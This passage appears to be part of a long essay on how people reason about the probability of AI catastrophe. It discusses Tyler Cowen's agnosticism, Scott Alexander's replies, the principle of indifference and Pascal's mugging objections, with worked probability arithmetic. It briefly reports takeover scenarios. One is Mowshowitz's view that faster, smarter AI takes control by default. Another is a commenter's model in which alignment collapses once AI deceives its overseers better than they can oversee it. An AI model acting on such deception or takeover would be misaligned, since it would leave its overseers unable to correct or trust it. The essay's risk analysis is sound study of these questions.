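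Outside reviewers can test whether an argument is sound without estimating the risk themselves. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report from February 2026, in which the company rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research as very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding lowers P(A) in the formula, but it does not show that the risk was high. How much the risk estimate should rise depends on the fallback.

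### "Don't worry, it can't happen"

Anthropic's verdicts apply to its current models, and future models will be different. Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* describes a similarly titled 1940 *Scientific American* article in which J. Harrington tried to calm fears that experiments with uranium would set off a vast explosion. French physicists had split uranium atoms and found that the neutrons released were too fast to split many more, so the chain reaction soon died out. The physicists warned that this might hold only for their experiment, which used a large mass of uranium under water. But Harrington wrote that most scientists thought it very likely to be true in general.

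The experiment was sound, but it was a mistake to apply its result to conditions that engineers could change. They could build a reactor by slowing the neutrons with another material, or a bomb by using a form of uranium or plutonium that fast neutrons split easily. The United States set up the Manhattan Project two years later. In the formula's terms, the inside estimate was fine for the French apparatus, but P(not A) was large for everything else.

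Sandberg sees the same pattern in claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or carry out a harmful plan. Such a result supports a general claim of safety if nobody can change its conditions, or if it extends smoothly to new ones. Otherwise, it has to rule out something the danger depends on. For instance, proving that AI systems will always make some false statements would not show that they are safe, because people make false statements too and can still be dangerous.

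The same history also includes a reassuring argument that was right. Some physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and in a 1946 report Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued that it would not. Sandberg's comparison therefore shows one common way in which reassuring arguments fail, but not how often they fail. AI is exposed to this kind of failure because developers are deliberately changing the conditions. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In April, after finding errors in its own training, testing and security, Anthropic had written that these errors posed no significant danger with the model it was then assessing, but that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

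## Tyler Cowen's radical agnosticism: from "nobody can foresee it" to "it is unlikely"

The economist Tyler Cowen, a professor at George Mason University, described an AI catastrophe as unlikely because nobody can calculate such things, whereas the physicists who defended RHIC had a calculation behind their claim that disaster was unlikely. Cowen made this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a short essay published on the blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

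Cowen starts by observing that most living Americans have taken for granted both American dominance over much of the world, with the physical safety it brought, and the absence of truly radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, and thinks events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. He thinks hardly anyone is ready for this, and suspects that optimists and pessimists about AI are mostly just finding ways to cope.

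His main comparison is the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have helped cause Europe's wars of religion. Cowen would still take it "in a heartbeat". He argues that nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what printing would do, and that the same was true at the start of the fossil fuel era. He thinks people can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but not the medium-term or long-term ones. Similarly, he says someone could have warned that fire would burn everything, but it was still good that people went ahead with it.

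Cowen then turns to people who predict a high risk of extinction from AI, and declines to argue with them on their own terms: "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." Here he moves from the claim that nobody can foresee how AI will turn out to the claim that each specific scenario is unlikely. The history of printing gives some support to the first claim but none to the second. A person with no idea how AI will turn out also has no idea whether a given outcome is unlikely.

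Cowen supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he distrusts long arguments for doom. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so people who imagine the future from scratch find it easier to describe disaster than how a society holds together, and they become gloomier the longer they talk. At some point, he thinks, their "inner Hayekian" should pull them back. (The economist Friedrich Hayek stressed how little any one person can know about a whole society.) Cowen calls extinction from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

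He then imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. Cowen replies that the calm of recent decades will end anyway, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option. People can only choose whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He says AI offers cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer American lead. Waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

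### How unlikely scenarios add up

On one reading, Cowen's sentence about specific scenarios is true. Almost any sufficiently detailed description of the future is improbable. Any particular five-card poker hand has a chance of about 1 in 2.6 million, but about 42 percent of deals contain exactly one pair, because more than a million different hands do. "An AI catastrophe" is like the pair because it covers many possible events involving different systems, companies and decades.

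Suppose there are 1,000 specific futures, only one of which can happen, and each has a 0.1 percent chance, so all of them are pretty unlikely. If 100 of them end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 100 × 0.1 percent, or 10 percent. If 500 of them do, it is 50 percent. Cowen's sentence is equally true in both cases, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It also applies to the good futures, each of which is just as unlikely.

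Adding the chances this way is correct only if no two routes to disaster can both happen. If 100 routes were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5 percent. If they all had the same cause and always happened together, it would be only 0.1 percent. A sceptic could therefore argue that the many published disaster scenarios are versions of one scenario. That would be a good reason for a lower estimate, but the sceptic would need to know something about AI to make the case.

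In a reply to Cowen, Zvi Mowshowitz asked what counts as a specific scenario. An observer of the first humans with fire could have predicted that they would multiply, master more of nature and destroy much of what other animals value, without foreseeing any particular invention. Mowshowitz's fear about AI is just as general. He thinks that systems much more intelligent and faster than humans, which can be copied and given goals, will take control of the future by default, and that most of the ways this could go are bad. He may be wrong, but Cowen's examples don't show that he is. In 1450 it would have been reasonable to expect cheap books to spread dangerous ideas along with useful ones, even though nobody could have foreseen Mao's Red Book.

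### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that "it'll be fine". Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, so he thought people would probably survive, but he considered the argument bad however things turned out. He wrote that people had used it for years about the arrival of advanced AI, although something could still happen soon even if we have no idea when it will happen. He had trouble working out the strongest version of Cowen's case, so he tried three versions.

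One version of the argument relies on base rates. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so it takes a strong argument to move an estimate away from "very low", and nobody has one under so much uncertainty. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone was safe. There is no base rate for alien starships or for machines more intelligent than humans.

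People can always find something to use as a base rate. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate of about zero. Alexander counters that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times since *Australopithecus*, wiping it out each time, which suggests a rate of about 100 percent. Online, this kind of exchange is called "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's reference class with a new one.

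Both counts have problems. Fossils show that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in East Africa at the same time for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody knows how most early human species died out. The inventions are better documented, but a hundred harmless cases don't imply a rate of zero. The learning rule for a coin of unknown bias gives a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1 percent, that the next invention is the first deadly one. The count of inventions also has the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the case for RHIC, because no one would be left to record an invention that had killed everybody. A base-rate argument might still be right, but it would be a forecast based on the assumption that AI is more like the printing press than a new species, and Cowen had just denied that anyone can make such forecasts.

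The second version assigns every possibility an equal probability. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, convert them or buy uranium. They might be on their way to Venus, or long dead. If "they kill everyone" is one entry in a list of a hundred, its probability is 1 percent, and adding another hundred entries halves it. Alexander objects that the entries are neither equally specific nor equally likely. Aliens whose religion requires them to give out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years should get a lower probability than aliens who want to study us. This version is closest to Cowen's wording, although his examples of fire and printing also suggest the base-rate argument.

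The last version treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander recalls doctors who reassured people early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question. Cowen has come close to this argument elsewhere. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes an interview in which he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described "not convinced" as "null hypothesis football", in which each side takes its own view, safety or danger, as the default and expects the other to disprove it.

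Alexander also asked what probability "distant possibility" meant. It could mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that a survey suggested was typical among AI researchers. A reader who wants reassurance will probably take it to mean much less than 33 percent, though Cowen never argued for a number that low.

### Does total ignorance mean 50 percent?

Alexander then proposes his own rule, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone with a different number has to argue for it. This applies the principle of indifference, which says that if nobody has any reason to rank *n* possibilities, each should get a probability of 1/*n*. The principle works well for a die, because its six faces are physically alike and everybody agrees on the list of possible outcomes.

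Nobody has an agreed list of outcomes for AI, and the answer depends on how a person divides them up:

| List of possible outcomes | Chance of existential catastrophe if all entries are equal |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Extinction; survival with humanity's prospects permanently ruined; neither | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe; stagnation; moderate progress; great flourishing | 1/4 |

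Each list covers every possibility, and someone who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one list to another. Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, described this defect in *A Treatise on Probability*. If people who know nothing about a book's colour assign a probability of 1/2 to its being red, they should do the same for black and for blue, and the three probabilities then add up to more than 1.

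The problem remains when the unknown is a quantity. Suppose all anyone knows about a research project is that it will take between one and ten years. Spreading credence evenly over the possible durations gives a 44 percent chance that it finishes within five years. Spreading credence evenly over the possible speeds, from a tenth of the project per year to all of it, gives 89 percent. Both calculations start from the same information, because a project's speed determines its duration.

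The rule fails even for nonsense words. A person who gives 50 percent to "bloxors are greeblic" and 50 percent to "bloxors are greeblic and purple" has to be certain that bloxors are purple if they are greeblic, despite knowing nothing about bloxors.

So Alexander's objection to a list of a hundred scenarios also applies to his list of two. This only slightly weakens his case against Cowen, because he didn't get his 33 percent from the rule, and he is right that a low estimate needs reasons as much as a high one does. But a person with no reasons either way doesn't have to say 50 percent. They could have an imprecise credence that runs from near 0 to near 1, which would fit the phrase "radical agnosticism" better than Cowen's own conclusion does.

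Pessimists can misuse indifference too. Mowshowitz argued that a true agnostic should consider all the possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, most of which contain little that humans value. But the future won't be drawn at random from these possibilities, because developers train AI systems towards some behaviours and away from others. People disagree about how well this training will work, and counting the possibilities doesn't settle that disagreement.

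### If no option is safe

Cowen's better argument is about stasis, and Alexander does not discuss it. His long quotation from the essay skips from the "distant" possibilities to "take the plunge", leaving out the plane objection and Cowen's whole answer to it.

The argument doesn't need catastrophe to be unlikely. Let *p* be the chance of an existential catastrophe if developers go ahead at full speed, and *q* the chance if they slow down. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *B* the expected benefit of having advanced AI sooner. Someone who weighs costs against expected benefits should go ahead if

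*B* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

If *p* and *q* are equal, whether at 1 percent or 40 percent, the right-hand side is zero and any benefit is enough. A person could therefore agree with Alexander about the size of the risk and still take Cowen's advice.

But *p* and *q* have to be nearly equal. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, going ahead makes sense only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Radical uncertainty about both options does not make *p* and *q* equal. If all anyone can say is that each lies between 1 and 40 percent, they could differ by as much as 39 percentage points in either direction. Assuming that they are equal would be another use of the principle of indifference.

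The uncertainty cancels only if the alternatives to AI carry a similar risk of irreversible loss. The end of American dominance could lead to war and poverty, but societies usually recover from these, whereas extinction is permanent. Slowing down would also have to bring no safety benefit. Mowshowitz agreed that stasis was impossible and said he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he answered that if everyone must eventually board a plane, people should work on aeroplane safety first. If a few more years of research would make advanced AI easier to control, *q* is lower than *p*.

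Cowen gives reasons why *q* might be higher. AI could help prevent other disasters, and if America waits, the first very powerful systems may be Chinese ones, which he would trust less. These reasons are relevant because they bear on the difference between the two options. But they are also forecasts about diplomacy, Chinese AI and American power, and some extend well beyond the short term in which he thinks forecasting works. He therefore has definite expectations about the results of waiting while remaining agnostic about extinction.

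Even if Cowen is right about China, the chance of catastrophe could still be high. To illustrate this, Mowshowitz supposes a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it, though he does not endorse these numbers. In that case, America should perhaps go ahead, but nobody should describe the 50 percent as undefined and treat it as almost zero.

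A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, offered another reading, in which Cowen is defending a general policy of letting people act on their own judgement when the consequences are unknown. Modern civilisation depends on this policy, the argument goes, and should keep it because it has worked. This is probably the most charitable interpretation, and it fits Cowen's remark that disaster stories are easy to tell, since a society that stopped for every such story would have banned many useful things. But the policy has worked with technologies whose harms people could survive and correct, so its record offers little guidance on a technology that might leave no survivors.

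### Cowen's later statements

By May 2023 Cowen was instead asking for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him saying on the podcast EconTalk that he had asked many well-informed people for one. He said that COVID and climate change had models that anyone could examine and test against data, but that twenty years of worry about AI had not produced "a single model". In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen shared the show's summary, according to which the worriers "need to make a more convincing case".

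Cowen's request for a model is hard to reconcile with his March essay. If nobody can foresee such futures, a model won't help, and arguing about its assumptions would be the kind of engagement he had advised against. By asking for one, he implies that good evidence could change his mind, which makes his position easier to test. One commenter on the forum post about his challenge stayed closer to his original view, calling any modelling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge", Hayek's phrase. Another had already built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. That commenter reported that Cowen agreed the model was cool but not actual evidence, which seems fair for a first attempt.

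Cowen's claim that AI can't be stopped has changed much less. In a March 2026 column in The Free Press, he warned that governments might want to put the brakes on AI but that America's enemies would not. Later that year, he wrote there that a friend had asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI. He answered "Not much" and saw a clear path for further progress.

Cowen has become more willing to forecast. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a keynote in which he argued that, because of "human bottlenecks", AI would raise economic growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent and would not cause mass unemployment. Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) reported that Cowen saw the main problem as adjustment. According to the Cato Institute, he and hundreds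 of others signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. These forecasts concern the medium-term effects of a radical technology, which in 2023 he thought nobody was good at predicting.

By September 2026, Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the investment advice he had received from them was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off. This advice is consistent with fearing extinction. Shares are worthless to a dead investor, so their price mostly reflects what people expect if humanity survives. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction and an 80 percent chance of a boom should hold much the same shares as someone who is certain of the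 boom, though they have less reason to save. Markets can therefore show that someone was wrong about the boom, but they are a poor test of beliefs about extinction.

### Ngo's two norms for stating a probability

When Ngo wrote his post, he was thinking mainly of his debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone if development continues. His diagnosis also fits much of the exchange between Cowen and Alexander, which took place within days of the post. According to Ngo, people follow different norms about what a stated probability should include. Under "inside view norms", they report what their model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate would put the chance of cooperation at "almost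 zero" under the first norm, but might say 10, 20 or 30 percent under the second. The two norms correspond roughly to an inside estimate and an all-things-considered one.

Ngo thinks people often need to adjust their estimates because they are asking the wrong question. Someone asked in 1823 whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have listed every science they knew or could imagine and probably still have missed computer science. Someone asked in 1923 whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years would not have known what to say about humans who had merged with machines. In such cases, a more honest answer gives one percentage to yes, another to no, and the remainder to "this is the wrong question" or to whatever the person can't foresee.

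People seldom report the remainder. Ngo observes that they usually count it against whichever claim they think has the burden of proof, and he calls this unprincipled. Suppose someone's answer is 30 percent for catastrophe, 20 percent against, and 50 percent that they can't tell. They will report a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if they think the burden is on those who predict it, and 80 percent if they think it is on those who deny it. Cowen's step from agnosticism to "pretty unlikely" looks like an extreme version of the first case, in which the remainder is nearly 100 percent and all of it counts against catastrophe.

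Ngo describes how the difference ruins conversations. One person says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90 percent, because they see almost no way for humanity to survive. The other replies that nobody can forecast well enough to be so confident. Both become frustrated, and they never discuss the reasons. Ngo advises people to describe their model instead, for instance by saying that they see "vanishingly few plausible paths" to survival. A listener might take this to mean 10, 50 or 90 percent, but the two can still discuss the paths. In 2024 Alexander, by contrast, defended giving probabilities even to unique events.

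Some commenters on Ngo's post doubted that better wording would be enough. One cited Cowen, who would hardly have been satisfied if Yudkowsky had said "at least 10 percent" instead of "more than 90 percent", because Cowen rejects this whole way of reasoning about AI. Ngo replied that there were deep philosophical disagreements, but that he didn't know whether they would matter once people discussed the details. He also thinks this kind of uncertainty seldom affects what people should do, since the best plan is usually the one their models support. Cowen's essay is a counterexample, because the uncertainty is his main reason for ignoring the pessimists' models.

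Another commenter pointed out that doubt about one's model can increase worry. If researchers can't predict when an AI system will understand its own situation, they will find it harder to make the system safe. A reply made the more general point that model uncertainty reassures people only if the estimate they fall back on is reassuring.

One commenter wanted to make this ignorance less vague by naming the assumptions on which a forecast depends, such as whether AI can speed up AI research cheaply, and saying what would happen if each proved false. Ngo answered that he meant a deeper uncertainty, such as whether a concept like an AI "bootstrapping" itself to greater ability will turn out to mean anything useful. That kind of doubt is real, but it is hard to argue with, and people can raise it against any forecast they dislike.

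For that reason, another commenter on Ngo's post wanted anyone who calls a subject unpredictable to explain why, and to be consistent about it. Nobody can predict the path of a pinball beyond a certain number of bounces, because small errors grow with each one. Others can check this specific limit, and it doesn't stop a skilled player from keeping the ball in play. Cowen's essay offers no comparable explanation, only examples of technologies whose effects surprised people. He also now forecasts 2.5 percent growth. If he can foresee how human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect on the economy, he needs to explain why nobody can foresee anything useful about whether people will keep control of AI.

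## The Pascal's mugging objection: from "speculative" to "vanishingly improbable"

Cowen treated extinction from AI as one unlikely future among many. Other critics think it so improbable that only the enormous stakes could make anyone care about it. They compare people who worry about AI to the victim of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. If the comparison holds, the worry is a mistake in reasoning, and critics can dismiss it without learning anything about AI.

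### From the wager to the mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a doubter should try to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, and if not, they lose only a few pleasures. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If eternal happiness has infinite value, any probability above zero that God exists gives belief infinite expected utility. A chance of one in a trillion then has the same effect as a chance of one half, so evidence about God's existence stops mattering.

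A common answer is that there are many possible gods, including one who sends only atheists to heaven. Every option then has infinite expected value, so expected value gives no reason to prefer one over another.

This answer doesn't work if the reward is finite. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

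A sensible person gives the story a tiny probability, but Yudkowsky argued that the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. One formal version of Occam's razor assigns a probability of roughly 2<sup>−*n*</sup> to a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to describe. If an extra arrow takes ten more bits, it makes the story about a thousand times less probable but raises the number of victims from 7.6 trillion to a number too long for anyone to write out. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, but he worried that an AI system built to follow the theory strictly would, and he had no satisfactory solution.

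*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with easier arithmetic. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal tenfold the next day if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal refuses and, when asked, puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money in the wallet. Pascal reasonably replies that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100.

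The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

Pascal hands over his wallet. His mistake, if he made one, was to name a probability that would stay the same whatever the mugger promised. For any cost *c* and any fixed probability *p*, the mugger can make the deal look worthwhile by promising a reward larger than *c*/*p*.

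Pascal could have kept lowering the probability as the promise grew. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a reason to do so: anyone who invents a threat can make it as large as they like. Pascal could also have limited how much he values happy days. If no reward were worth more to him than a million happy days, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward would never be worth more than a ten-billionth of a day. Or he could have ignored probabilities that small.

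### The charge against people who worry about AI

Don Howard, who writes about the ethics of technology, makes this objection without mentioning Pascal. *Apocalyptomania* responds to a 2017 speech in which Elon Musk called AI an existential risk. Howard objects that if people assign "infinite negative value" to an imagined future, it outweighs every possible benefit, "however slight the probability". Every innovation carries some tiny risk of an unimagined disaster, so by this logic nobody should ever invent anything. He calls this reasoning the "apocalypse fallacy" in a companion essay on risk analysis.

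Howard is right that the logic is absurd, but people who worry about AI don't need it. The deaths of eight billion people would be a finite loss, so the size of the probability matters. An innovation with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of killing everyone causes 0.000008 expected deaths, which nobody needs to worry about. At a 1 percent chance, the figure is 80 million. Howard therefore has to show that the chance of AI killing everyone is slight.

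In the companion essay he argues that estimates for one-of-a-kind events are "nothing but blind guessing". If so, he can't know that the chance of an AI catastrophe is slight. He also argues that nobody was trying to build a general system because the market wanted specialised ones. That would be a good reason for a low estimate if it were true, but OpenAI and DeepMind were already aiming for general AI when Musk spoke, and companies now sell general-purpose models to more than a billion people.

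The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the comparison with Pascal explicitly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They observe that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all future lives. Reducing the risk would then always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think this idea has a powerful hold on people who work on AI safety.

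They then make a different argument in the same passage. Even if one counts only the billions of lives at risk in a catastrophe, they write, "even a 1% risk" would justify drastic policies, such as stopping AI development. They therefore think it vital to recognise that the estimates were not produced by any method. But acting on a 1 percent risk to billions of people is not Pascalian. Their objection here is to the evidence for the 1 percent, and it does not depend on the comparison with Pascal's mugging.

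A more recent example comes from the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, who shared a stage with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio in Montreal in April 2026. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), on the blog Pluralistic, Doctorow recalls Bengio insisting that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow thought this was a version of Pascal's wager, and he asks how anyone would know when they had lost the bet. He writes that people have already spent $1.4 trillion trying to build such an AI and could go on spending forever without admitting that it isn't coming.

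It's reasonable to ask what would change a believer's mind, but the $1.4 trillion is not the cost of Bengio's wager, because companies spent it on building AI and he wants precautions against it. Bengio's probability threshold is also much higher than Pascal's. In Wiblin's *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he says that "even a 1% chance" of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable to him.

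### "We think it's 10 percent"

The usual reply to the charge is that people who worry about AI don't think the risk is tiny. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI systems from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, he gave two estimates of the chance of an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems control what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the chance within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

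Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He was referring to future systems, and ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) relays a BBC report that he called the risk from existing models "low".

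Sceptics report similar figures for the other side. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, puts Scott Alexander's estimate at between one in five and one in three. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, the blogger describes asking people who work in AI safety, for a magazine article, how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. They gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and occasionally 99. None gave a figure like one in a sextillion and then appealed to the vast number of people who might live in the future. The blogger's own estimate was about 1 percent, which is small but not infinitesimal, since about the same share of people have red hair.

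These statements show that the charge misdescribes what Christiano, Hubinger and many others believe, though their estimates may still be wrong. If Bostrom's mugger had claimed a 10 percent chance that he was telling the truth, Pascal would have had no more reason to believe him. Christiano and Hubinger know far more about AI than the mugger's victim knew about magic, but experts can also mislead one another. The blogger points out that among people who are 99 percent certain of extinction, an estimate of 50 percent can seem moderate.

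Some people have made the argument the critics describe. The blogger calls it "very silly" to conclude that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the long-term future makes a project the most important thing anyone could do. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* turns such reasoning into a new dialogue, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it.

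One can tell the two kinds of argument apart by dividing the probability by a million and seeing whether the advice changes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. If the work cost a billion dollars, each life would cost about $125, which is a bargain. If the reduction were a million times smaller, the same money would save about eight lives at $125 million each, and almost any health charity would do better.

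So Gowers's argument depends on the probability, as an ordinary cost-benefit argument should. A mugger would make up for a lower probability by adding six zeros to the promise. Someone who counts only living people can't raise the stakes that way, because there are only about eight billion of them. But the critics' worry is fair when someone counts everyone who might ever live, because the stakes can then be raised as the mugger raises them.

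### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Gowers's 0.1 percent is the amount by which a group of people might reduce the risk. It isn't the risk itself, and people on both sides of this debate often confuse the two. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks that critics and defenders have both gone wrong here. (People in this debate write "p(doom)" for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

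In Thornley's example, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all of humanity to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land the right way in exchange for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 percent. He is right about the chance of hell, but that gives you no reason to pay, because the chance that your wallet changes the result is still tiny.

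So a high probability of catastrophe isn't enough to justify working on AI safety. Suppose that a field of 10,000 people reduces the risk by one percentage point in total, whether from 50 percent to 49 or from 10 to 9. Divided equally, the share of each is

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. With eight billion lives at stake, this amounts to 8,000 expected lives per person, without counting any future generations. The equal division is a simplification, since some people will contribute far more than others and some nothing at all.

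The baseline risk still matters, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. If the baseline is *p* and a field of *N* people removes a fraction *f* of it, the average share is *p* × *f* ÷ *N*. If the risk is 10 percent and the field removes a tenth of it, the average share is the one in a million above. If the risk were one in a billion, removing the same fraction would give an average share of one in 100 trillion. A high baseline risk makes it possible for one person's work to matter, but doesn't show that the work will matter.

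Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference to AI is high enough, because almost everyone is within about four social connections of a president or the head of an AI company. This argument is weak, because the same is true of people who want to influence those leaders on any other subject. But one-in-a-million chances are common in ordinary life. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them with voting. It cites an early estimate that the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N in an election with N voters. With ten million voters, that is between one in ten million and one in a million. If the better party would improve the lives of ten million people by $100 each, a vote is worth $100 to $1,000 to the public, which is a good return on an hour's effort.

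A commenter on Thornley's post rejected the comparison because voting also helps keep democracy going, whichever side wins. Voting also takes much less time and effort than a career. The bigger difference is that past elections show roughly how often the result is close, whereas the one percentage point in the AI example is made up and might even have the wrong sign. Another commenter noted that many people in AI safety think some respected projects in their field make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. If someone has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing one, the benefit falls from 8,000 expected lives to 800, and slightly different guesses would make it negative.

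A law or treaty might change the risk by a whole percentage point, so a government deciding whether to act doesn't need to divide the effect by 10,000 the way an individual does.

### When is a probability small enough to ignore?

Some philosophers think people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The idea dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends a modern version. Monton argues that people who always follow expected utility can needlessly end up poor or dead, because they keep giving up valuable things for prizes they will almost certainly never receive. He lets each person choose a cutoff, within reason, and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.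 Bostrom's Pascal thought the chance that the mugger would pay up was five times smaller than that, so under Monton's cutoff he would keep his wallet.

Any cutoff creates its own problems, because the result depends on whether a person considers risks separately or together. The post on small probabilities estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would therefore never look. Over fifty years of crossing one road a day, their chance of at least one serious injury would be about 14 percent, far above the cutoff.

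*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes a deeper difficulty. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, which has a 99.9 percent chance of working. This looks like a good trade, and so does each later trade, which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has given up a certain year for a chance of about one in 5 sextillion of living for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years.

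Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who accepts every trade reckless, and such a person would presumably also pay the mugger. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they turn down a prize ten times as large to avoid a minute drop in the chance of getting it. With Monton's cutoff, this happens at around the 35,200th trade, where the ticket goes from being worth a fortune to being worthless. The only other option is to deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

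Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Fanaticism here means that a gamble with any probability of winning above zero is better than any certain benefit if its finite prize is big enough. Wilkinson doesn't find this appealing, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. Some of them would make the right choice depend on how well life went in places and times that the choice can't affect, such as ancient India. Petra Kosonen has shown that a trader can lead people who ignore small probabilities through a series of deals that leaves them worse off for certain. She has also argued that ignoring small probabilities wouldn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

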